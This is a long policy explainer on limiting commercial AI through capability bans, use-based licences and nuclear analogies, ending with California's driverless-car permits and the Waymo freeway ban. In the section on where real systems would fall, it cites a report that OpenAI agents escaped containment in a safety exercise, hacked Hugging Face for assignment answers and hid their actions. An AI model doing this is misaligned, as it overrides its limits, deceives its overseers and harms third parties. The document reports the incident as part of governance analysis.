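# Limiting the commercial use of capable AI: scope restrictions and the nuclear comparison

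## What is being proposed, and what does it borrow from nuclear governance?

Some researchers and campaign groups want governments to limit which AI systems companies may sell, or what customers may use them for. Under the first kind of proposal, the state would keep AI systems above a certain level of ability off the market for all buyers. Under the second, a company could sell a capable system, but only for a stated scope of use, meaning the tasks, users, settings and actions that a regulator has examined and approved. Advocates of both often point to nuclear technology, where governments license power reactors to operate within defined limits and keep weapons work separate from civil use.

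The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes the fullest case for keeping some AI systems off the market in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He wants governments to stop companies from building AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, at or above the level of top human experts. Companies could still sell what he calls Tool AI, which stays under human control, typically because it lacks a high degree of at least one of those properties.

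ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes approval by use most plainly in its policy brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, which calls for a new American agency to run the scheme. Anyone building a product on an approved model would need an application licence, and would have to declare the product's purposes and economic sectors to get one. The brief also lists prohibited capabilities, including intelligence above the human level in general tasks, so it combines the two forms. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) goes further towards approval by use. It would score each deployment separately to determine whether an AI system is "allowed to operate here, for this purpose, under these conditions".

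A ban on a class of systems blocks a product even if every customer means well, whereas a licence for a defined use allows a model in some settings but not others. Such a licence works only if someone can tell the settings apart and keep the model to the permitted ones.

### What a system can do and what it may do

That last condition would be easy to meet if all AI were narrow. A narrow system learns one task or a small family of tasks, such as recognising images or playing chess, and needs retraining for anything else. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, including some that nobody specifically trained it for. ChatGPT and its competitors run on general-purpose models, and the most capable of these at any given time are called frontier models. Aguirre contrasts narrow and general-purpose systems by how predictable they are. A strong chess program makes moves that no human could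 foresee, but it can only play chess. With a general-purpose model, even the range of its abilities is uncertain. GPT-4's developers trained it to predict text accurately, and it acquired abilities that they had neither predicted nor intended.

Capability and permitted use are nearly the same for a chess program, then, but they differ for a general-purpose model. Capability means what a system can do when someone tries to get it to, whether or not its maker intends or permits that use. Suppose a small company sells secondary schools a chemistry tutor built on a general-purpose model that it rents from a large developer. The approved use is explaining reactions to sixteen-year-olds. Under a licence for tutoring, the underlying model can still write software and draft contracts, and it may be able to help a determined user with a synthesis that no school would teach.

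### Where a rule can apply

Governments could intervene at several points between the factory that makes the chips and the classroom. The chemistry tutor passes through all of them.

Developers train the most advanced models on tens of thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, and few companies can make those chips. TIME's *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024) proposes starting with control of the chips and extending it back to the machines that make them and forward to the trained models. ControlAI proposes a compute licence for cloud providers and data centres that run above 10¹⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps, per second. Licence holders would have to track their hardware and know who their customers are. Because the licence applies before a model is trained, the rule is the same whether the model will teach chemistry or write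 malware.

ControlAI would require a licence for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and applicants would have to present plans for reducing risk and for shutting the system down. Aguirre would add a hard cap, initially 10²⁷ FLOP, on the total computation behind any model's output, and a second cap on how fast models run. If the tutor's underlying model needed more computation than the first cap allowed, no developer could lawfully build it, even if the tutor itself were harmless.

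The third point is how the developer releases the model. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) distinguishes permission to publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, from permission to offer access through an API, a connection over which customers send requests to the developer's servers. If the tutoring company uses an API, the developer can filter the pupils' questions or cut the company off. If the company has downloaded the weights, it can run and alter the model without asking anyone, as can everyone else who has downloaded them. Aguirre therefore wants regulators to assume that users of widely available models will remove any protections they can.

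For the application itself, the tutoring company would declare tutoring as its purpose and education as its sector. ControlAI's proposal would grant automatic approval to a product that closely resembles one already licensed and adds no significant capability. A physics tutor on the same model might therefore be approved easily, but selling the product to industrial laboratories as a research assistant presumably would not be.

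The last point is liability for harm. If a pupil burns her hands following an AI tutor's wrong instruction, courts ordinarily ask who was at fault. For AI that is at once highly general, highly capable and highly autonomous, Aguirre would instead hold the makers to strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, and to joint and several liability, under which each responsible party is liable for the full harm and the parties divide the shares among themselves. Developers of weaker, narrower or more passive systems could stay under the ordinary rule by making a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A tutor that only answers questions would probably qualify for the ordinary rule.

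Rules early in this sequence affect a handful of large companies and rest on quantities an inspector can count, but they have almost nothing to do with how customers use the product. Rules late in the sequence directly address use and damage, but by then thousands of firms may be involved and the capable model already exists.

### Two nuclear regimes

"Nuclear governance" covers two arrangements with different purposes, and AI proposals borrow from both, often without saying which.

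One is the licensing of civil reactors, which each country does for itself. An operator needs permission from a body such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf notes in *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023) that, under the conditions of the licence, operators must follow the regulator's safety requirements and have a legal duty to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2024) explains that the US classifies reactors by purpose, and that this classification affects the route to a licence. Power reactors produce heat or electricity for commercial and industrial use, while non-power reactors are for research, training and testing. The traditional route has two steps, a construction permit and then an operating licence. On a newer route, which a 2026 NRC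 staff paper discusses for large reactors, the regulator can certify a standard design and issue a combined licence to build and operate a plant. On either route, the permission covers a particular kind of reactor under particular conditions, and the applicant must prove that it is safe.

The licence for a defined use applies this idea to AI. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* draws on the NRC in this way, along with the American regulators of aircraft and medicines.

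The other arrangement is international and concerns weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and keep the right to use nuclear energy peacefully. The five recognised nuclear powers keep their arsenals for the time being and undertake to negotiate on disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance through nuclear safeguards, which are material accounting and inspections. The non-proliferation specialist Ian Stewart explains in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023) that safeguards are meant to give confidence that no one diverts the material they cover to weapons.

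President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953 in his "Atoms for Peace" initiative. A historian of the agency points out in RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the first international nuclear authority came more than a decade after the end of the Second World War. She adds that the initiative also served to legitimise nuclear technology despite its risks. A regulator proposed by an AI company could do the same for AI. As for the system's results, TIME counts 32 countries with nuclear power plants and nine with nuclear weapons. The system has also had failures, and Quartz cites North Korea, which expelled the agency's inspectors and left.

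Nuclear weapons controls and reactor safety regulation serve separate purposes. A reactor can pass every safeguards inspection and still be badly run, and running it well does not prevent its use in a bomb programme. National regulators license reactors and can order them to close, while the IAEA publishes safety standards but has neither power. A proposal to keep a class of AI systems out of everyone's hands borrows from the weapons regime, whereas a proposal to require approval for each use borrows from the reactor regime. Because the two regimes have different purposes, the success of one is poor evidence for a proposal modelled on the other.

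### How the comparison entered AI policy

The comparison reached a wide political audience in May 2023. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the US Congress that a new agency should license the development of large models. A few days later he and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post about future systems far more capable than human experts. They expected the world to need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". Any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power, would come under an international authority. That authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely a system is used, and set security requirements for it. Companies could begin voluntarily, and individual countries could follow.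 They wanted projects below the threshold to be free of such regulation, including licences and audits.

The body that OpenAI's founders proposed combines the roles of the IAEA and a national nuclear regulator. The IAEA does carry out inspections, but national regulators test for safety and restrict deployment. The founders in effect proposed an international version of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and named it after the IAEA. Many later proposals for an "IAEA for AI" have the same ambiguity.

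Objections came quickly, from Stewart in June 2023 and from Khlaaf in October. Khlaaf argued that the comparison was selective. Nuclear safety engineering, she wrote, starts from the premise that small failures compound into large ones, so regulators examine every part of a plant, including the fuel, software and concrete. A company that takes the comparison seriously cannot ask for nuclear-style licensing of future systems while maintaining that the present systems it will build them on need hardly any regulation. Khlaaf also doubted that there was any scientific basis for expecting human-level general AI, but her charge of inconsistency holds whether or not she was right about that.

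Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has cited the IAEA as an example for AI governance, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a framework similar to the nuclear one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) separates national rules from international ones. It starts with national rules, such as approval before large training runs, then adds an international agency to harmonise and monitor them, and offers access to advanced chips as the reward for taking part. Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that a nuclear framework inflates expectations and draws attention away from practical, sector-by-sector regulation. Their objection is much stronger against the treaty model than against licences for defined uses, because such licences are close to sectoral regulation.

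The comparison is still used at the United Nations. In September 2026 a candidate to succeed Guterres called for AI regulation similar to that of nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). Two months later Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026), a much faster pace than that of nuclear governance.

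### What scholars have used the analogy for

Academic work on the subject began well before 2023. Sophia Hatz reviews 43 works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). She searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the open web by keyword for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed up reference lists. Each work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she defined broadly enough to include Cold War arms races. She excluded works that did not engage sufficiently with a nuclear case or theory, made no explicit recommendations for AI, or only argued for extending existing law to particular applications such as AI-enabled weapons.

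Hatz sorts them into four problem areas. The first is the early history of a transformative technology. Toby Ord, for example, studied how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security, and concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them a long lead. The second is international security, where scholars adapt deterrence theory or treat advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material. The third is international institutions and agreements, including the "IAEA for AI". Most analyses that discuss this idea stress its limits, such as the difficulty of monitoring software that changes fast and spreads easily. The fourth is domestic safety regulation, a relatively new area in which scholars look to the regulation of nuclear power and other high-risk industries such as aviation. Hatz finds these scholars quite optimistic that governments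 can adapt proven methods to AI.

Critics usually say that AI and nuclear technology are too different for the comparison to be useful. The most basic difference, listed in a chart in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), is that AI is general purpose and nuclear weapons are not. Hatz accepts the differences but argues that the analogy has three uses that do not require close similarity. First, it supplies concepts. Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues, for example, adapt mutual assured destruction into a theory of how rival states might deter each other from racing to build superintelligence. Second, it supplies warnings, and the differences help here because it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Third, it widens the range of options that people are willing to discuss. In the 1940s governments seriously considered handing dangerous nuclear activities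 to an international body, under the failed Baruch Plan among others, so a comparable idea for AI has some precedent.

Hatz's argument is persuasive as far as it goes, but her sample favours authors who had found something to borrow, because she required recommendations and a worked nuclear case. Someone who thinks the comparison worthless has little reason to write such a paper. Her finding also gives limited support to the proposals described above. A licence for declared purposes or an inspectorate for data centres would be a policy taken directly from the nuclear field, and Hatz herself says that direct transfer requires a close similarity that her three uses don't need.

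## Which AI systems would be kept off the market?

To keep some AI systems off the market, a regulator needs a description of them that an inspector can apply to a particular product. Aguirre gives the most detailed one, based on the three properties named earlier: autonomy (how independently a system acts), generality (how wide a range of tasks it covers and how well it adapts to new ones) and intelligence (how competent it is at cognitive tasks). A system can have much of one property and little of another.

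### Aguirre's tests and tiers

Aguirre supplies a test for whether each property is "strong". A system has strong autonomy if it can perform tasks of many steps, or take complex actions that matter in the real world, without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it able to do so. Driverless cars and financial trading bots pass, but GPT-4 does not. A system has strong generality if it has a wide scope, succeeds at tasks for which nobody deliberately trained it, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 passes, but AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, does not. A system has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general system must do so across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold passes, as does o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in late 2024, but GPT-4 does not.

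The number of strong properties fixes a system's risk tier from RT-0 to RT-3. The top tier, RT-4, depends on computation.

| Tier | What puts a system there | Duties before training | Duties before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | Depend on risk and use; may include a safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Register with the developer's national authority | Safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below an authorised level, plus independent audits, with approval in every country where people can use the model |
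| RT-3 | Strong in all three | National authority approves a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees the limit on risk, plus cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch that nobody can remove, alignment with human values and robustness to malicious use |
| RT-4 | Over 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in operation | Prohibited until states agree to lift the cap | Prohibited until states agree to lift the cap |

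Only RT-4 is a flat prohibition. A company could in principle sell an RT-3 system, but RT-3 will work much like a ban until someone can provide the required guarantee. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a stated probability of failure with a reason to believe it, as in other safety-critical industries. Programmers can already prove mathematically that a short program has a simple property, such as obeying an off switch. Aguirre hopes that AI will make such proofs possible for much larger programs, perhaps even for AI itself, but admits that this is very ambitious.

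The tiers track general capability, which is an imperfect guide to danger. Aguirre lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and video games, as an example of both generality and intelligence. That puts it in RT-2, a tier above GPT-4, so it would need registration, a safety case and outside audits. A narrow, passive expert system for virology would be in RT-1. Aguirre recognizes the virology problem and suggests in a footnote that especially risky uses should push a system into a higher tier, which makes the tier depend partly on use.

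Regulation of this kind takes years: the EU's AI Act entered into force about three and a half years after it was proposed. Aguirre would therefore start with liability, which legislators can clarify sooner. Creating or operating a highly general, capable and autonomous system would count as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, like handling explosives, and would carry the strict, joint and several liability described earlier. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and judges could order a dangerous project to stop.

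Developers could return to ordinary fault-based liability through any of several safe harbours, including those for weak, narrow and passive systems. Weak means below human experts at the intended tasks, and passive means able to do very little without direct human control, even after modest modification. An agency or an accredited auditor would have to approve the safety case. A system with a guarantee of safety and control also qualifies. So does any model at least a factor of ten below the computation caps, for which the developer need only supply credible estimates. A developer that built an autonomous, general, expert-level agent with well under 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore avoid strict liability, although the agent would still fall in RT-3 once the tiers came into force.

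### Where real systems would fall

AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence and GPT-4 only in generality, so both belong in RT-1. Their developers would not have needed permission to train them, though a regulator might have asked for a safety case before release. A driverless car is strong in autonomy and weak in generality. Aguirre does not rate its intelligence, but under his test the car enters RT-2 once it drives as well as an expert human, which awkwardly means that a car that drives better is subject to heavier requirements than one that drives worse. In either tier, its maker avoids strict liability because the car is narrow, and existing vehicle rules still apply.

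o3 appears in his examples only under intelligence. It answers questions on almost any subject, so it surely passes on generality as GPT-4 does, which puts it in RT-2. Its autonomy is harder to judge. Elsewhere in the essay Aguirre offers o3 with added tools as a possible case of expert-level general AI, at least in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences, and he describes that class as having "significant but limited autonomy". The same model could be RT-2 as a chatbot and close to RT-3 once a customer connects it to tools.

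An agent on sale in December 2026, such as Anthropic's Fable, is easier to place. Customers can give it most kinds of work that people do at a computer, and agents of this class often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They are strongly autonomous and strongly general. They match experts in programming and mathematics, but it is unclear whether their expertise is broad enough, because Aguirre does not say how broad it must be. On the natural reading they belong in RT-3, the tier he designed for AGI (artificial general intelligence). A system can belong there without being what he calls full AGI, which would equal top experts at essentially every cognitive task.

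Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such agents also exceed the RT-4 caps, because developers disclose the training computation of only some models. Agents may reach the speed cap first. Aguirre estimates that o3 spent 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each puzzle in the ARC-AGI reasoning test, where competent people need perhaps 10 to 100 seconds. To solve the puzzles as fast as those people, o3 would have to run at around 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which is Aguirre's limit.

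His table has no exemption for models already on sale, so the makers of today's agents would have to produce an RT-3 safety case or withdraw them. They would struggle to show robustness to malicious use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that users can get past frontier models' protections fairly easily. Controllability would be at least as hard to show. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. For an open-weight model, nobody could honestly promise a kill switch that users cannot remove. The scheme would take the leading agents off the market,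 probably for years, and leave chatbots of GPT-4's class on sale.

### When one property brings the others

The most valuable kind of Tool AI would be an expert on every subject that answers questions and does not act. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that pushing hard on any one property tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He also notes, in a table of AI's missing abilities, that developers can turn language models into agents with wrappers, which are ordinary programs that call the model repeatedly and act on its output.

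The concession matters more than its place in a footnote suggests, because a system counts as strongly autonomous if someone could easily make it so. If adding a wrapper is enough, an expert-level general language model is strong in all three properties even when its maker sells it only as a chat window. Hardly any of the best language models would then fall within RT-2. Aguirre mentions two ways to avoid this. Developers could train "myopic" models with weakened planning ability, or build "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Either would make the product less valuable, since a doctor or an engineer who consults an expert very often wants to know what to do.

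### Prohibiting particular abilities

ControlAI's brief would ban certain abilities directly, even in models too small to need a licence. An AI system must not surpass humans at general tasks or be "unbounded", which seems to mean that its developer cannot make a robust safety case about its dangerous capabilities. It also must not escape its designated environment or improve or develop other AI systems. It must not access external systems and networks without authorisation, or with authorisation if the regulator judges the access unsafe.

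Read literally, the rule against AI improving AI is the widest of the four. It covers both a student who asks a coding assistant to help train an image classifier and the leading laboratories' main plan, which is to automate AI research. Dean Ball, a former White House official who was about to join OpenAI when he wrote Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, says there that all of these laboratories intend to spend a substantial part of their computing power on this. Specialised AI would remain legal. In The Epoch Times' *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI promises to leave "many benign specialised AI applications" untouched.

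The group has since tried another definition in a British bill it drafted, which was announced in ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in September 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that it targets systems that can seriously damage national security because they can defeat or get round human authorities. Private members' bills like this one rarely become law.

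Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar kept the comparison with humans in their American bill. Their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly by the power to disempower humanity, but also as any system that equals or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The summary does not specify whether "human" means a typical person or an expert. Aguirre judged in March 2025 that general-purpose models had already reached parity with typical people across a wide variety of tasks. If typical people are the standard, the bill would ban ordinary chatbots as superintelligence and have a new federal agency supervise their destruction, while the British wording would not cover most of them.

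### Freezing the frontier

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would restrict AI mainly by the amount of computation used to train it, because nobody can confidently predict before training what a new model will be able to do. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction, and its website includes *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Countries that joined would ban superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. To stay well short of that, they would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and runs above 10²³ FLOP that further train existing models. They would report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but not smaller ones, to a new international agency in advance. The agency could examine the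 code and data, test the resulting models and pause a run that showed worrying abilities or behaviour, but the run could start if the agency didn't reply to the report within 30 days.

The draft treaty also restricts research that would make frontier models more capable or cheaper to train, as well as research on training with scattered or consumer hardware, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and better AI chips. The agency would sort this research into controlled work, which it would monitor, and banned work, which nobody could fund, teach or publish.

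The systems that stay legal under the draft treaty would mostly be ones that already exist. Companies could keep running older models, including versions of ChatGPT, on monitored chips. The agency's council could, by a two-thirds vote, make exceptions for fields such as driverless cars and medical technology, even for training runs above the limit. The treaty would therefore freeze the range of products on sale, whereas Aguirre's scheme would reduce it. For example, an existing agent that would need an RT-3 safety case under Aguirre's tiers could stay on sale under the treaty, but its more capable successors would be illegal.

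That leniency made sense in August 2025, when, according to the notes to the draft treaty, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for ordinary use to speed the arrival of superintelligence much. The notes add that it is much harder to check what a model is being used for than whether someone is training a new one. Laboratories now plan to hand AI research to their models, so permission to keep running them is a larger gap in the treaty than it was then.

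In a related proposal from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, Scher and colleagues keep the same thresholds but build the agreement around the United States and China. They also require approval for every training run in the middle band. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation among the narrow applications that remain permitted. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement gives up beneficial capabilities and imposes costs on industry and financial markets. The limit would also affect more than the largest models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times what they would allow.

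### Reserving only the most dangerous work

Forethought, a research organisation, has published a much narrower proposal in a note that its author describes as work in progress. An international project would have a monopoly on training runs that both exceed a computation threshold and aim at AI that can meaningfully automate machine-learning research or chip design, or that can produce catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. The reasoning is that fully automated AI research would make progress extremely fast, so systems that are easy to control could give way to superintelligence before anyone had time to respond.

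Companies could do everything else, including work at the cutting edge, and sell the results. Forethought also proposes that governments pay for abilities that help society cope, such as forecasting, policy analysis and finding agreements that benefit both sides. Only a handful of companies could afford training runs above the threshold, so the project could audit those companies during training and place supervisors on their staff. Forethought accepts that nobody can specify the forbidden capabilities exactly, but points out that the law bans financial fraud without listing every form of it.

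The comparison with fraud is not very reassuring, because much of machine-learning research is programming, so a company that sets out to build a better programmer will probably get a better AI researcher too. A rule based on the developer's aim might allow all the leading coding agents, while a rule based on the model's capabilities would probably prohibit most of them. Forethought lists a related worry, that outsiders might fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one, and concedes that such problems may prove too difficult to solve. The author would still accept a little more danger to get the helpful capabilities.

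### Would Tool AI deliver most of the benefits?

Aguirre thinks that humanity would lose "surprisingly little" by stopping short of AGI. He argues that people have barely begun to exploit existing systems, and he quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thinks that models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of strong growth. Some of the most capable systems are also narrow and take little computation to train. AlphaFold, for example, took about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4. A developer could also combine general and narrow abilities by spending half its computation on general training and half on making the model superhuman in a few fields. Scientists could then use such tools themselves, and no artificial scientist would be needed to replace them.

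He admits that cures for diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost", but argues that waiting is reversible and rushing may not be. If AGI has some enormous benefit that tools cannot supply, people can get it later, once someone knows how to build AGI safely, and almost everyone will still share in it. The exceptions are people who die of curable diseases in the meantime, so the argument weakens as the wait grows, and Scher and colleagues think a halt might last decades. The argument still has force for someone who believes the risk of extinction is substantial, but to someone who puts that risk near zero, waiting only delays the benefits.

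The case for relying on narrow systems has become much weaker in mathematics. In 2026, general-purpose models that were not specialized like AlphaFold solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. AlphaFold is still a good example of what a small, dedicated system can do in the laboratory sciences, but a policy that allowed only narrow AI would now give up a great deal.

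Aguirre's Tool AI is broader than narrow AI, however. A model that writes a proof for mathematicians to check does not have to act in the world. If it is truly passive, it belongs in RT-2, and a company could sell it after a safety case and audits if it stayed under the caps. Whether Tool AI keeps the benefits seen in mathematics therefore depends on whether anyone can build an expert-level general model that customers cannot easily turn into an agent, which is the difficulty in his footnote. Under the draft treaty, it depends on when the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP takes effect. If the limit had taken effect in 2025, nobody could have trained these models without a special exception, but if it took effect now, mathematicians could keep the ones they have.

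### The economic objections

In June 2026, Ball objected to two recent restrictions. The US government had revoked public access to Fable, and OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies at the government's request. Ball thinks the risk of catastrophe is real and wants licensed private auditors to examine the laboratories. But several of his objections apply to any rule that keeps frontier models from the general public.

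A developer earns back much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up and margins shrink, so each week of delay in releasing it is expensive. A limit that applied equally to every developer would reduce this cost, because it would also slow competitors and keep a permitted model near the frontier for longer. But it would not slow foreign companies outside the rules.

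Ball also argues that investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that American companies can sell AI to the whole world. If the government outlaws those sales, the country will have built too many data centres, which could also hurt the nuclear, gas and battery projects that depend on AI's demand for power. Aguirre had offered a partial answer the year before. He expects Tool AI to remain an enormous industry, with heavy demand for chips to train and run smaller models, and more room for start-ups. Forethought likewise expects companies to make major profits from AI that cannot do AI research. Neither estimates how much demand would disappear. Ball's objection is more persuasive against a sudden ban than against limits that investors can see coming.

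Another objection, which Ball makes, is that developers find out which protections work by watching large numbers of people use a model, and that societies discover what a general-purpose technology is for only by spreading it widely. This counts against RT-3, which demands the evidence before release. Aguirre would reply that governments can rarely undo the spread of a capability once a system is out. Both points are sound, and they favour trying out systems whose failures people can contain before releasing any others.

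Ball's most political worry is that restricting access leaves the strongest AI with governments and a few large firms, and the public cannot see how they use it. Aguirre also fears concentrated power, but he expects AGI itself to produce it and wants nobody to have such a system. A ban would meet Ball's objection only if it applied to the laboratories and the state as strictly as to their customers. Forethought's international monopoly is more vulnerable to that objection because it would deliberately give the most dangerous capabilities to one holder.

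## How would a licence for a defined use work?

Makers of driverless cars already have to write down the conditions in which a car may drive itself. Engineers call this description an operational design domain, and California requires one before a company can put driverless cars into service. The state's permit contains most of what a licence for a defined use of AI would need.

### From a list of conditions to a safe stop

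The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) defines the domain in *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* as the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". These conditions can include weather, time of day, and types of road and traffic. The DMV's rules in *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* base a permit on that definition.

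The manufacturer starts by listing the conditions in which its cars will drive themselves, known as the domain. It must certify that the cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside the domain. It must also name common conditions that the cars cannot handle reliably, and explain how a car detects weather bad enough to make it stop. Local authorities receive a description of the domain, with a list of the public roads the cars will use and the days and hours when they will run.

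The maker of an ordinary car must then complete at least 50,000 test miles on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain", so miles in dry suburbs cannot replace miles on a foggy bridge. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that companies must cover this distance twice, first with a safety driver and then without one. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage. The company must also submit a year's records of collisions and hard braking, and a safety case that covers cyberattacks and day-to-day operations as well as the driving software. The department approves the application only if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of death or injury.

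Once in service, a car has to detect when it is about to leave its domain. A map and a clock are enough to enforce limits on area and hours. To detect heavy rain or a closed lane, the car depends on its own sensors and on software that interprets their readings correctly.

When a car reaches the edge of its domain, either a person must take over or the car must bring itself to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Where possible, it first moves out of traffic. A car without a driver must have a link to remote staff, who must answer emergency services within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

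A permit stays valid until the company surrenders it or the department suspends or revokes it, but it covers only what the company applied for. The company needs an amended permit to add a type of road, a new area or a new model of car, to change the operating hours, to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, or to drop a restriction. For an ordinary car, the amendment requires an updated safety case and another 25,000 test miles, and the company cannot make the change until the department approves it.

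### The freeway ban on Waymo

California used its power to shrink a domain in November 2026. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had expanded onto freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. In May 2026 its cars drove into active construction zones. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company paused freeway rides and in June filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen incursions. By the end of July, Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, the cars were about to return with software that was supposed to handle closures and construction better.

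On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The department restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the order keeps driverless Waymo cars off all California freeways until the company shows it has fixed the problem. The cars kept running on city streets. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in other states, where the department has no authority, though Potter notes that it kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

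The legal ground was "imminent hazard", which the California DMV defines as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue while officials investigate. The DMV could act before anyone was hurt, and Waymo says the incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. A company can ask for a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

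Because the permit specifies where the cars may drive, the department could respond proportionately by withdrawing permission for freeways and leaving the rest in place. A regulator that could only grant or revoke a licence would have had to choose between closing the whole taxi service in California and letting the cars keep driving among road workers.

The case is less encouraging about detection. A construction closure can appear overnight on a road that was inside the domain the day before, and the car has to notice it whether the permit requires the car to handle closures or avoid them. Waymo's cars failed to respond properly even after a recall aimed at this problem, as the department stressed to KQED in *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. Yet the company does not expand carelessly. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes closed-course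 trials followed by phased testing on public roads. Waymo claims 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, but that figure covers all its driverless miles, so it is weak evidence of how its cars behave in a freeway work zone.

### Aviation's finer description

The domain of a whole vehicle is too coarse for the neural network inside it, because the network's behaviour depends on its training data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing guidance on this problem. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) turns part of that guidance into a sequence of steps.

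Developers first write a concept of operations. It identifies everyone who will use the system, with their responsibilities and expertise, and describes how the work is split between people and machine. It also includes scenarios in which the system is outside its intended conditions, to show how it falls back. The developers then describe the operating conditions of the whole system, which EASA calls the operational domain. They break the system into functions and identify the ones that machine learning will perform. For each learned component, they write a separate, more detailed domain that gives the range of every parameter and how often its different values should occur. They trace those parameters back to the description of the whole system where they can.

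Developers can check their data against the detailed description of the domain. If an aircraft will meet other aircraft at every altitude up to some limit, a dataset made up mostly of low-altitude encounters is not representative, however large it is. The description also helps developers estimate how well the component will perform on new cases and decide what it should do with inputs unlike its training data.

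Werner and colleagues apply their method to collision avoidance. The ACAS X system advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft, using precalculated data that are too large to store easily on certified avionics. A neural network can compress the data but loses some information. Other engineers have therefore proposed a hybrid design, in which a "safety net" around the network keeps the compressed data correct, so that the system does not pass on the network's mistakes. This principle also matters for language models.

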